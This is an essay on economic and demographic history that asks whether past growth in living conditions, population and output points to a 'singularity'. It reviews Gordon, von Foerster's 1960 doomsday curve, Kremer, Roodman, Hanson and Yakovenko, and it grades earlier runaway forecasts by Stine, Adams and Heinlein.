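| Communication | Letters, telegrams | Radio, telephone in 37% | Television, telephone in about 90% | Smartphone, internet, AI |
| Deaths in first year, per 1,000 babies | about 175 | 47 | 20 | under 6 |

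Every row of the table changes in kind between 1870 and 1940, but only communication does between 1970 and 2026. Infant mortality has kept falling at a similar percentage rate, while the absolute drop has shrunk from about 128 deaths per thousand births between 1870 and 1940 to 27 between 1940 and 1970 and 14 between 1970 and 2026.

The economist Paul Krugman wrote in a Business Standard review of Gordon's book that a modern person could walk into a 1940s apartment and find it "basically functional". He thought they would miss television and the internet but would not be horrified.

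Gordon says that since 1970 progress has been concentrated in entertainment, communications and computing, on which American households and businesses spent only about 7 percent of national income in 2014. He considers the microwave the only important new kitchen appliance since 1970. Many of the earlier gains, he argues, could happen only once. For example, houses that were freezing in winter and stifling in summer are now 72 degrees Fahrenheit (22°C) all year, and the population has already moved from farms to cities.

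Free time fits his account least well. Despite running water and washing machines, housewives' housework fell by only a few hours a week between 1900 and 1965, the economist Valerie Ramey found in NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*. Families had fewer servants, expected cleaner clothes and better meals, and did at home some work that they had once paid others to do. Among all women of prime working age, housework fell by six hours a week up to 1965 and by about twelve more over the next forty years, as women took paid jobs and men did more at home. So most of the fall in women's housework came after the special century, and it owed at least as much to jobs and customs as to machines. Paid hours fell earlier. Production workers' weeks shrank from 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to 52 in 1920, and unions and New Deal laws brought the 40-hour week by the end of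 the 1930s.

### Many measures at once

Someone still has to choose which conditions a household table compares. Luke Muehlhauser tried to make that choice in advance in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project from 2017. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know how large a truly large change is. He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most basic to him and looked for a measure of each that reached back to 1000 BCE. He ended up with six: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people above extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in democracies, and war-making capacity. He used war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to send bombs around the world in hours can do the same with people and medicines.

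He drew the six measures on one chart, each with its own scale, rather than averaging them into one index. All six stay close to flat for nearly three thousand years and bend sharply upward soon after 1800. World life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its old peak. Average income, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Nothing else in recorded history produced a comparable bend. Even the Black Death, which by his estimate killed nearly 10 percent of the world's people, was followed by a return to roughly the old life expectancy.

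Some of the flatness comes from Muehlhauser's assumptions. Nobody measured world poverty before 1820, so he drew a slowly rising line, and he did much the same for life expectancy. The energy and war figures cover only the leading regions of East and West. The democracy data start in 1800, and he assumed zero for every earlier year. The six measures also count as fewer than six separate pieces of evidence, because energy, income and weapons all depend on the same machines. But the bend is too large for these faults to explain. It also appears on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line.

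He found no usable long-run data on happiness, friendship or slavery. Someone who thinks those matter most can accept his chart and still doubt that life improved as much as it shows.

In *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, Leandro Prados de la Escosura (2021) built a composite index that starts in 1870. He scored each country from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, schooling, income and political freedom, then multiplied the four scores and took the fourth root, so a very low score on one sharply lowers the combined score. The world average rose from 0.077 in 1870 to 0.115 in 1913, 0.193 in 1950 and 0.409 in 2015. Other ways of combining the scores gave different levels but the same trend.

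Its results can look odd. China scored 0.250 in 2015, slightly below sub-Saharan Africa's 0.266, although Chinese people lived more than 15 years longer and were much richer. China's low score for political freedom outweighed these advantages.

Neither set of figures shows living conditions improving as soon as industry arrived. In England, health stagnated after the 1820s and yearly working hours reached new heights in the 1830s, according to Positive Check (2021), an economic history blog. Researchers still disagree about whether the English were better off by 1850 (LSE 2022). So during most of DeLong's first stage, the inventions were changing where people worked and for how long, but many people may have gained little.

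### Whose lives changed, and when

Even in the United States, the change took a long time to reach everyone. The U.S. Census Bureau found that in 1950 about 7 in 10 nonfarm homes were in decent repair and had a private bath, a flush toilet and hot running water, compared with 2 in 10 farm homes. It also found that nonwhite families lived in much poorer housing than white families. A third of all homes still lacked full plumbing in 1950, and a sixth did in 1960. Krugman's functional apartment was in a city, but a farm family in 1940 could easily have been living much as its grandparents had in 1870.

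The dates are later still in the rest of the world. Prados de la Escosura compares a rich group of Western Europe, Japan and countries such as the United States and Australia with everyone else. In 1975 the average outside the rich group was 0.198, roughly the rich group's level in the 1880s. By 2015 it was 0.364, still below the rich group's 0.409 in 1950. Rijpma found a similar overall pattern in a separate study for the OECD, *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, with great progress and convergence across the world but large remaining gaps between regions.

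Health gains reached poorer countries ahead of other improvements in living conditions. Prados de la Escosura found that longer life accounted for half of these countries' gains between 1914 and 1950, when many of them were still colonies and few people could afford new drugs. He credits the spread of germ theory, which led to cheap measures such as better public hygiene and teaching people how infections are passed on.

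A woman born in a Chinese village in 1955 is almost exactly Nordmann's age. She probably grew up with oil lamps and well water, and now she can cross the country by high-speed train and pay for lunch with her phone. She has lived through most of the changes he divides between his grandmother's lifetime and his own, and a comparison of lifetimes that started with hers would show change speeding up. A reader of Mason's post made a similar objection, writing that the industrial revolution "is still happening" in countries such as China. It has hardly begun for some people, since about 730 million, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, had no electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency.

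### Hand-picked lists and uncounted gains

A period can look more or less inventive depending on what you list, as readers pointed out in comments on Nordmann's essay. One of them, TomC, at first agreed that little had changed in his lifetime, but changed his mind after listing everything new he could think of since about 1957, including pacemakers, brain scans, container shipping, satellite navigation and online shops.

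It has the opposite fault, since it counts many versions of the same thing separately, such as videotapes, DVDs and Blu-ray discs. A fairer method would start from what people need to do each day and compare how they did it at each date, as the household table does. This favours Gordon, but it is also biased because it has no row for things that nobody did before, such as seeing a grandchild's face from another continent, which few people in 1870 felt they lacked.

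In his best-known argument, Gordon offers a choice between two options. Option A keeps running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing invented since. Option B includes everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but water has to be carried in by hand and the toilet is an outhouse. His audiences laughed because Option A was so obviously the better choice, though he admitted that he had not tried the question on 15-year-olds.

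The choice Gordon poses is lopsided because it sets ten years of inventions against plumbing, which took more than half a century to spread. It is also less hypothetical than he supposed. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who thinks Gordon's conclusion is wrong, answers on his blog, The Technium, that farmers in rural China really had taken phones before toilets. The United Nations noted in 2013 that about 6 billion people had access to a mobile phone and only 4.5 billion to a toilet. But cost explains this as much as preference does. A family can buy a phone for a few days' or weeks' wages, while building a sewer takes a government or a lot of digging.

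Another objection is that official figures miss the value of free internet services. National income counts what people pay, so a free map or video call adds almost nothing to it. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up search engines for a year, and the median answer in 2017 was about $17,500. Such answers run high because people ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Still, even a tenth of that amount would be a large gain.

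The same gap affects the figures for Gordon's century. William Nordhaus, reviewing Gordon's book in The New York Review of Books, pointed out that standard measures leave out the impact of electricity, telephones and cars when they first appeared. A review from the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that no measure of national income includes the great fall in infant deaths. Correcting for everything missed would therefore raise the figures for both periods. It would probably raise them more for Gordon's century because, though a free search engine is worth a lot, parents in 1870 would have given far more to keep a child alive.

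### The four tests, 1750 to 1970

The period passes the test of acceleration. Travel went from the horse to the jet, and by Prados de la Escosura's index, world progress sped up from about 0.9 percent a year before the First World War to 1.4 percent between 1913 and 1950. Growth in the index later slowed to about 1.1 percent a year from 1975 to 2015, while record life expectancy rose in a straight line throughout. Because of the later slowdown, the whole period looks like Bisson's S-curve rather than a curve that rises to infinity.

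By 1970, the change had reached most families in the United States and nearly every part of life there. Most of the world's people, however, still lived in countries that had received the vaccines and some of the schooling but few of the pipes, wires and cars. If the singularity ended in 1918, as Shalizi claims, it left out most Americans too.

The change in living conditions most clearly passes the test of being a break. For thousands of years, most people's lives were filled with carrying water, washing clothes on a board, heating one room and expecting to bury a child. In rich countries, all of these have nearly disappeared. They did not return even in hard times, and American homes kept gaining electricity and plumbing through the Depression. Gordon notes that many New York residents lost light, heat, lifts and running water after Hurricane Sandy flooded the city in 2012. They waited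 for repair crews because the city no longer had the horses, wells or stoves to go back to.

**Unpredictability.** Shalizi doesn't name his defeated geniuses, but Thomas Malthus is a good candidate. He argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, which fits earlier centuries fairly well but fits the two since then badly. Gordon lists several confident dismissals of new inventions, including a 1943 remark by IBM's Thomas Watson that the world might want five computers, though historians have found no record of it. Many forecasters in the late 1940s made the opposite mistake and expected every family to own a vertical take-off aircraft within a generation.

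But people had plenty of warning of the changes that mattered most at home. Thomas Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, and electric light reached 80 percent of American homes only around 1940, so a well-informed person had more than fifty years to see it coming. The result is mixed at best, because long-range theories failed but nearer forecasts were often possible.

By 1970, rich countries had gone through a singularity in the sense of a break in living conditions, and other countries had begun to. Neither had passed a horizon of the kind Vinge had in mind.

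### Could it happen again?

Gordon and DeLong both doubt that another break this large will come soon. Gordon argues that the biggest changes could happen only once. That is true of each change, but it doesn't rule out other big ones, and Gordon warned against predicting an end to innovation.

The Industrial Revolution was probably not the first great break in living conditions. Farming had already transformed how people lived, starting around 10,000 BCE. Holden Karnofsky guesses on his blog, Cold Takes, that farming made the average life worse, with more hierarchy and slavery. He stresses that the evidence is thin, since most data on quality of life go back only to about 1700.

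Muehlhauser wanted a yardstick for future changes, and the gains on his industrial chart are large. He notes that curing every cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, while the world gained about 36 years after industrialisation. He expects AI that could do most human work to matter far more than that. In a comment on Nordmann's essay, TomC argued that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that what matters is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. If so, whether the past half-century was slow or fast is weak evidence about whether a singularity will come.

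For a second break to happen, a future household would have to differ from one in 2026 in most rows of the household table. Homes in rich countries already have light, water and warmth, so the differences would have to be in other things, such as whether adults need to work for a living, who cleans and cares for the old, and how many healthy years people have after 65.

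## Do the long-run records of population and output point to a singularity?

For thousands of years the world's population and its economic output grew faster the larger they became. A simple curve fitted to either record reaches infinity this century. But population left that curve in the late twentieth century, when people began having fewer children, and output has grown at a fairly steady pace for about 50 years. Researchers still disagree about whether the earlier growth was one smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps, and the ancient figures are too poor to settle it.

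### The date that passed

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, published the most famous version of the curve with two of his students. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted them to the formula

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the number of people in year t and the other letters are constants. The best fit was K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87. Since k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 percent.

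The population becomes infinite at t₀, which is 2026.87. The decimal falls in mid-November, and 13 November, a Friday in 2026, was von Foerster's birthday. Naming the day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have found the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I of England to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

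It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the rest. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and kept performing in public. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports from von Foerster's papers that they originally had humanity "choke" to death on doomsday, then changed this to being squeezed to death.

The paper's constants give these populations.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula's yearly growth |
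|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | about 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula's predictions were slightly too low for thirty years, but by 2020 they were more than three times the actual population. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that official forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s repeatedly underestimated population growth and that the formula was more accurate.

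According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, yearly population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, three years after the paper came out, but the population did not fall behind the formula until about 1993. In 1963 the formula implied growth of about 1.6 percent, so the real population was building up a lead. From the mid-1970s the formula's rate was the higher of the two, and the lead took nearly twenty years to disappear. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

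Demographers objected from the start that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. The formula's doubling time fell below nine months in about May 2025. One day before t₀, the formula gives 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. The actual population on 13 November 2026 was about 8.3 billion, and the day passed normally.

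### More people, more ideas, more people

Most animal populations follow an S-curve because crowding makes life harder. Von Foerster and his students thought humans were different because they can talk to one another. They argued that a larger human population can cooperate better against nature, so growth should speed up as numbers rise.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Total output is

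Y = A·p^α,

where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1 and the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Whenever people have more than they need to survive, more of their children live, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, which Kremer wrote as ȳ. The population that a given technology can support is therefore

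p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, doubling A eventually gives eight times as many people, each as poor as before. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, his notes for an economic history course, describes the same pattern for most people from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, when better technology increased the population without improving lives.

The second assumption is that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone else can then use it. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together gives

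(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p.

The percentage growth rate of the population is proportional to the population itself, which is the equation for hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million BCE. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and population alone explained about nine-tenths of the variation in growth rates. If this relationship held, a population of 100 million would double in about 960 years, and one of 3 billion in 32 years. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, population would become infinite in about 2024, almost the same date as von Foerster's. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because growth was close to zero for nearly all of the period and the slope of the line therefore depends mostly on the last few centuries.

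His other test avoids that problem. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several populations. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and supported more people per square kilometre. By about 1500 there were roughly 4.9 people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa together, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out thousands of years earlier. This is good evidence that population size matters, although there are only a few cases and the regions also had different crops and animals.

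Output grew even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows that between the years 1 and 1973, output rose roughly with the square of population, so when population doubled, output roughly quadrupled.

### How smaller families broke the loop

In Kremer's loop, more people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, the food keeps more children alive, and those children make a larger population. The last steps no longer hold. As countries grew richer, death rates fell and birth rates followed some decades later, which demographers call the demographic transition. Population surged in between. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 now, roughly the number needed to keep the population constant. IBTimes UK attributes the fall to easier access to contraception, more education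 and paid work for women, and the move to cities. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which people with high incomes have fewer children.

If the annual population growth rate rose by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 percent.

Von Foerster and his students had themselves proposed something like this, a control system they called a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate by half and bring the average family down to just over two children. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Except in countries such as China, which punished couples for having too many children, the rate fell mostly because people wanted smaller families.

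The broken loop also helps explain why growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output had accelerated over the previous 10,000. He thinks the same theory explains both. While extra output led to extra people, the number of people having ideas could grow faster and faster. Once extra output stopped leading to extra people, that number could grow only at an ordinary pace. In many models each new idea is harder to find than the last, so even steady growth requires more and more researchers. Rich countries have found them partly by moving a larger share of their people into research, which can't go on forever. Growth could speed up again if something other than people, such as AI, began supplying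 ideas.

### Adding chance to the curve

Real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a smooth curve leaves out. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, hoped that including them would make infinity merely possible instead of inevitable. He was working for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also employed Muehlhauser, and he used world output since 10,000 BCE because he thought it a better guide than population to people's capacity to innovate. His equation is

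dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW.

Y is world output. The first part of the equation describes how output changes on average, where s is the strength of the feedback, B determines how much growth speeds up as output rises, and δ allows for steady growth or decline. The second part adds random shocks, dW, whose size depends on σ.

Without chance and δ, output Y grows at the yearly rate sY^B. If B is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's model. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 683, 467 and 319, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 3,150 years. Output therefore still reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does for any B above zero.

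Roodman explains the feedback with a small example, in which one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, as building a copy of the whole economy would. Doubling technology as well makes everything twice as productive, so output quadruples. People can then invest four times as much, adding four units of each input instead of one, which takes each from 2 units to 6. All four inputs have tripled, so output grows ninefold, to 36. Standard growth theory avoids this spiral by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people spend on research.

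Output still exploded to infinity when Roodman's model included chance. He ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, and the median year of explosion was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. In the model, the probability that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69.

Those odds assume that the model is right, and Roodman's own test suggests that it isn't quite. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared the next actual figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be scattered evenly. Instead, growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted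 from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower.

Growth has stayed slower than the curve predicts. On the curve, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, in 1990 dollars. Output was $73.6 trillion in 2019 and has since grown by about 3 percent a year, so it would now have to grow by about 17 percent every year to reach that level on time. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, which Davidson wrote while working on his own study, calculates that the model gives a 50 percent chance of yearly growth of at least 30 percent by 2043.

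Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable. In a version of the model that includes natural resources, the boom uses them up and output collapses.

### One curve or a few jumps?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that ancient data are too weak to show that growth accelerated smoothly. They might equally well fit long periods of slow growth with a few jumps between them.

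The early output figures are mostly guesses about population multiplied by guesses about income. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people each living on $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence. In Muehlhauser's series, also in 1990 dollars, average income is $200 or less until 1800.

The population figures are also fragile. Common estimates are 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE, 231 million in the year 1 and 580 million in the 1690s. If the population had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did between then and the 1690s, it would have increased about 230-fold in those first 10,000 years. The estimates imply an increase of only about 50-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was 50% larger than estimated, which is well within the possible error, the later rate implies a 21-fold increase over the earlier period, compared with an actual 77-fold,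 and growth seems to have slowed down.

Garfinkel also estimated B from population figures up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. That rules out Kremer's value of 1 but not zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. Archaeologists have some independent evidence, because the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period is a rough guide to how many people were alive. These counts rise sharply in several regions at different dates, apparently when intensive farming began in each. A series of local jumps could look like a smooth acceleration in the world total. But the evidence is disputed, and some of the dates for intensive farming may have been inferred from the population jumps.

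Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong thing. He argued that it hardly matters whether B equals 1, since a growth rate that rises less than proportionally with size can still lead to infinity in finite time. He added that nobody can judge which model fits better without specifying how large the errors should be and whether they are independent. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts, and that these may all be over.

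Roodman is right about the mathematics. But Garfinkel's range includes zero, so the figures before 1700 can't show whether there was any feedback. The strongest evidence that B is above zero comes from the industrial era, and someone who believes in jumps can count that era as one jump.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already modeled history with jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided world output since two million BCE into growth modes, long periods that each have their own typical growth rate. His preferred model has three modes.

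| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE, where the data start |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A new growth mode can exist for a long time before anyone notices it in the totals, because a small, fast-growing sector makes little difference until it is a large share of the whole. Hanson gives the example of science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double.

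Hanson's model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three. A fairer test is how well the approach predicts data it was not fitted to. Hanson fitted a simpler version, the sum of four exponentials, to data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

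The estimated industrial doubling times are shorter than the world economy's recent one. Doubling every 6.3 years requires growth of nearly 12 percent a year, and the simpler version's 15 years requires almost 5 percent. The world economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson also extrapolated to a fourth growth mode, though he had only two earlier jumps in growth rate to work from, which is very few for a forecast. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between one and two and a half weeks, or to a matter of days in his revised version of December 2000. He thought such a change was likely within a century, but his estimates of the date varied a lot. One method gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and another gave 2067 and 2075.

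Roodman's smooth curve seemed to give a reason for thinking that a future explosion is almost certain. A history made of jumps removes that reason, but it does not rule out an explosion.

### Four phases of population growth

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, returned to von Foerster's question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (*Physica A*, 2025), using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, against time. Hyperbolic growth appears on this chart as a straight line, which makes it easy to see where the pattern begins and ends. The line reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite.

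He found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. Until 1700 the population follows

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C,

where T and C are constants. The first term is ordinary exponential growth, and the second is the feedback from population size. While N is small the first term is larger, so growth looks steady, and the feedback takes over as N rises. Around 1693 the constants change, and population growth becomes about four times as fast.

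| Period | Pattern | Year of infinity if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | Never |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Slowly accelerating | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing down | None |

Yakovenko therefore almost confirms von Foerster's date but rejects his claim that the curve covers two thousand years. The change around 1700 also supports the view that growth happens in jumps. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) uses another statistical method and dates the start of industrial growth to about the same year.

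Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But coal made little difference to the world economy until the nineteenth century, so the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes across Europe, Asia and Africa is a likelier cause of the early growth.

Ron Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion from similar data. His *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits one hyperbola to population and finds that the Industrial Revolution made no difference to it. In his related paper, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), the curve reaches infinity in 2037, but population starts to leave it in about 1950. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette, gives a date of 2052, plus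 or minus ten years, for both population and output. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, shows that a date around 2100 also fits fairly well if the exponent, k, is 1.17. The dates differ because a small change in the exponent moves the date by decades.

Forecasts also depend heavily on when they are made. Birchenall calculated that someone in 200 BCE who extended the population trends of the first farmers would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

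Yakovenko's forecast already looks too low. He expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, but it is already about 8.3 billion and still growing. To fall that far, the world's population would have to shrink by about 1.1 percent a year for 32 years, faster than Japan's is shrinking now. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's analysis of the past doesn't depend on his forecast, and all of these researchers agree that the hyperbolic phase of population growth is over.

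### What the totals mean for ordinary lives

World totals are a poor measure of the conditions of life. DeLong notes that people became shorter, sicker and more unequal when they took up farming, though farming looks like a great success in the totals. A chart of world output alone does not distinguish a century in which everyone's income doubled from one in which the number of poor people doubled.

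The record is more useful for showing how much could change within one lifetime. For most of history, the world's population stayed about the same over a person's life. At the growth rate Yakovenko found for the first farmers, it would have increased by about 2.5 percent over a 70-year life. Someone born in 1950 has seen it more than triple, from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion.

Growth rates of population and output rose until the 1960s but have not risen since. Population growth has fallen by more than half, and the doubling time of output is no longer shrinking. Neither record shows a singularity under way today, but they can't rule one out, because the totals for the centuries before 1700 also contained no clear sign of the growth that followed.

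The fall in fertility that ended the curve was a very large change in how people live. If births are two and a half years apart, a woman with five or six children spends about 16 years with at least one child under five, while a woman with two children spends less than eight.

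## How did earlier forecasts of runaway change turn out?

Forecasters who extrapolated rising curves to infinity were nearly always wrong, usually because the curves flattened soon after they wrote. Von Foerster's date for infinite population was one of many such failures. Forecasts of computing power were much more accurate, and since about 2024 most forecasters have underestimated AI.

### Stine's curves

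In 1961 G. Harry Stine, the rocket engineer who drew the speed curve mentioned earlier, published the essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the excerpt that the editor Judith Merril chose for an anthology, explains his method and lists his predictions.

Stine had good reason to complain that forecasters were too cautious. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and predicted that the first person would reach orbit between 1970 and 1980 and that the first trip to the Moon would take place in the 1990s. Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in April 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Stine also wrote that scientists in 1930 had not expected a controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, but physicists in Chicago produced one in 1942. Forecasts based on curves had been more accurate. By his account, Air Force officers drew a curve in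 1953 and concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, when Sputnik did.

Stine drew the speed curve by plotting the top speed of each way of travelling against its date. A walker managed 4 miles an hour in 30,000 BCE and a rider about 30 in 2000 BCE. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes went from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound by 1952, according to Stine's dating, and rockets came next. Stine noticed that each vehicle's speed levelled off, and that the overall curve kept climbing only because people invented new vehicles.

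On ordinary graph paper, the combined curve looks flat for thousands of years and then almost vertical. It still bent upward when Stine used a logarithmic scale for speed, and even when he added a reversed logarithmic scale for time. Such a time scale counts back from a chosen date, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on that date appears as a straight line. A curve that still bends upward would reach infinity sooner. Stine's date was 1982.

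A dozen or so data points from six ways of travelling can't support that conclusion. The last few points, from the aeroplane to the rocket, largely determine the date. For speed to reach infinity by then, somebody also had to invent the next vehicle within a few years, and Stine admitted he had no idea what it would be.

He thought all the other curves he had looked at would go vertical before 2000 too.

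| Stine's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| People in orbit in 1961 | Gagarin, April 1961 |
| A computer with as many circuits as the brain (he assumed 4 billion), perhaps by 1970 | About 1985, counting memory cells |
| One person commands as much energy as the sun generates, by 1981 | All of humanity now uses about a 20-trillionth of the sun's output |
| Near-infinite speed for crewed vehicles, by 1982 | The record in 1982 was Apollo 10's 40,000 km/h, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light |
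| Commercial fusion power within years | None by 2026 |
| Not enough room on Earth, early in the 21st century | Population growth peaked in 1963 |
| Anyone born after 2000 lives forever, barring accidents | The oldest are 25, and no treatment is known to slow human ageing |

Stine compared a feudal baron's serfs with the engine of a modern car. A 100-horsepower engine does the work of about 1,000 labourers. Going from that engine's power to the sun's in 20 years, as the energy forecast implied, would take 72 doublings, or about one every three months.

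The computer forecast is the only long-range one that came true, though later than predicted. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had about 16 billion memory cells, and single processors did not pass 4 billion transistors until around 2012. Stine's figure for the brain was also about 20 times too low, since people have some 86 billion neurons. But he was right to ask whether such machines would think and whether they could handle problems with too many variables for anyone to solve.

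Broderick (1997) blamed Stine's method of drawing one line through several separate histories. He made this argument in *STINE*, an email with a passage from a book he was writing about the singularity. Athletes also break records every year, he wrote, but nobody expects a runner to finish a mile in a tenth of a second.

Broderick was not sure how seriously Stine meant it, and the essay's tone and context don't settle the question. Stine promises "plenty of entertaining speculation" and a page later calls the subject downright serious. In a 1986 sequel, he dropped the most extreme curves and predicted only that, with reasonable luck, people a hundred years later would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

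### Adams, Heinlein and Toffler

The American historian Henry Adams had made a similar argument half a century before Stine. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by the useful power people got from coal, which he reckoned had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate it would have grown about 1,000-fold between 1900 and 2000. World energy use grew roughly tenfold in that century, so even if people had also learned to use energy four times as efficiently, useful power would have grown only 40-fold.

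Adams knew that growth has limits. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, he expected steamship engines to stop growing and coal to run short. But when he saw the electric generators at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, he imagined "infinite costless energy within a generation". Electricity became steadily cheaper, but it has never been free.

In 1949 and 1950, the American science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew a curve of human achievement rising ever more steeply, for an essay intended for *Cosmopolitan*. The magazine turned the essay down, and *Galaxy* printed it in February 1952 as "Where To?", according to the Heinlein Archive. "Cautious predictions are sure to be wrong," he wrote, as quoted in Writers Write's *19 Predictions For The Future From Robert A. Heinlein*.

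Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!* checked Heinlein's predictions for 2000. He expected personal flying vehicles, homes on the Moon, space travel for everyone, a cure for cancer and long lives with youthful looks, and none of these arrived by 2000. He also expected a telephone small enough for a handbag and a house telephone that would record messages, answer simple questions and transmit pictures. He was nearly always right about what would not happen, such as time travel and a permanent end to war, but those predictions are easier to make. In *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, the novelist John C. Wright graded the same list from A to D and judged most of it accurate, so the results depend a good deal on who does the grading.

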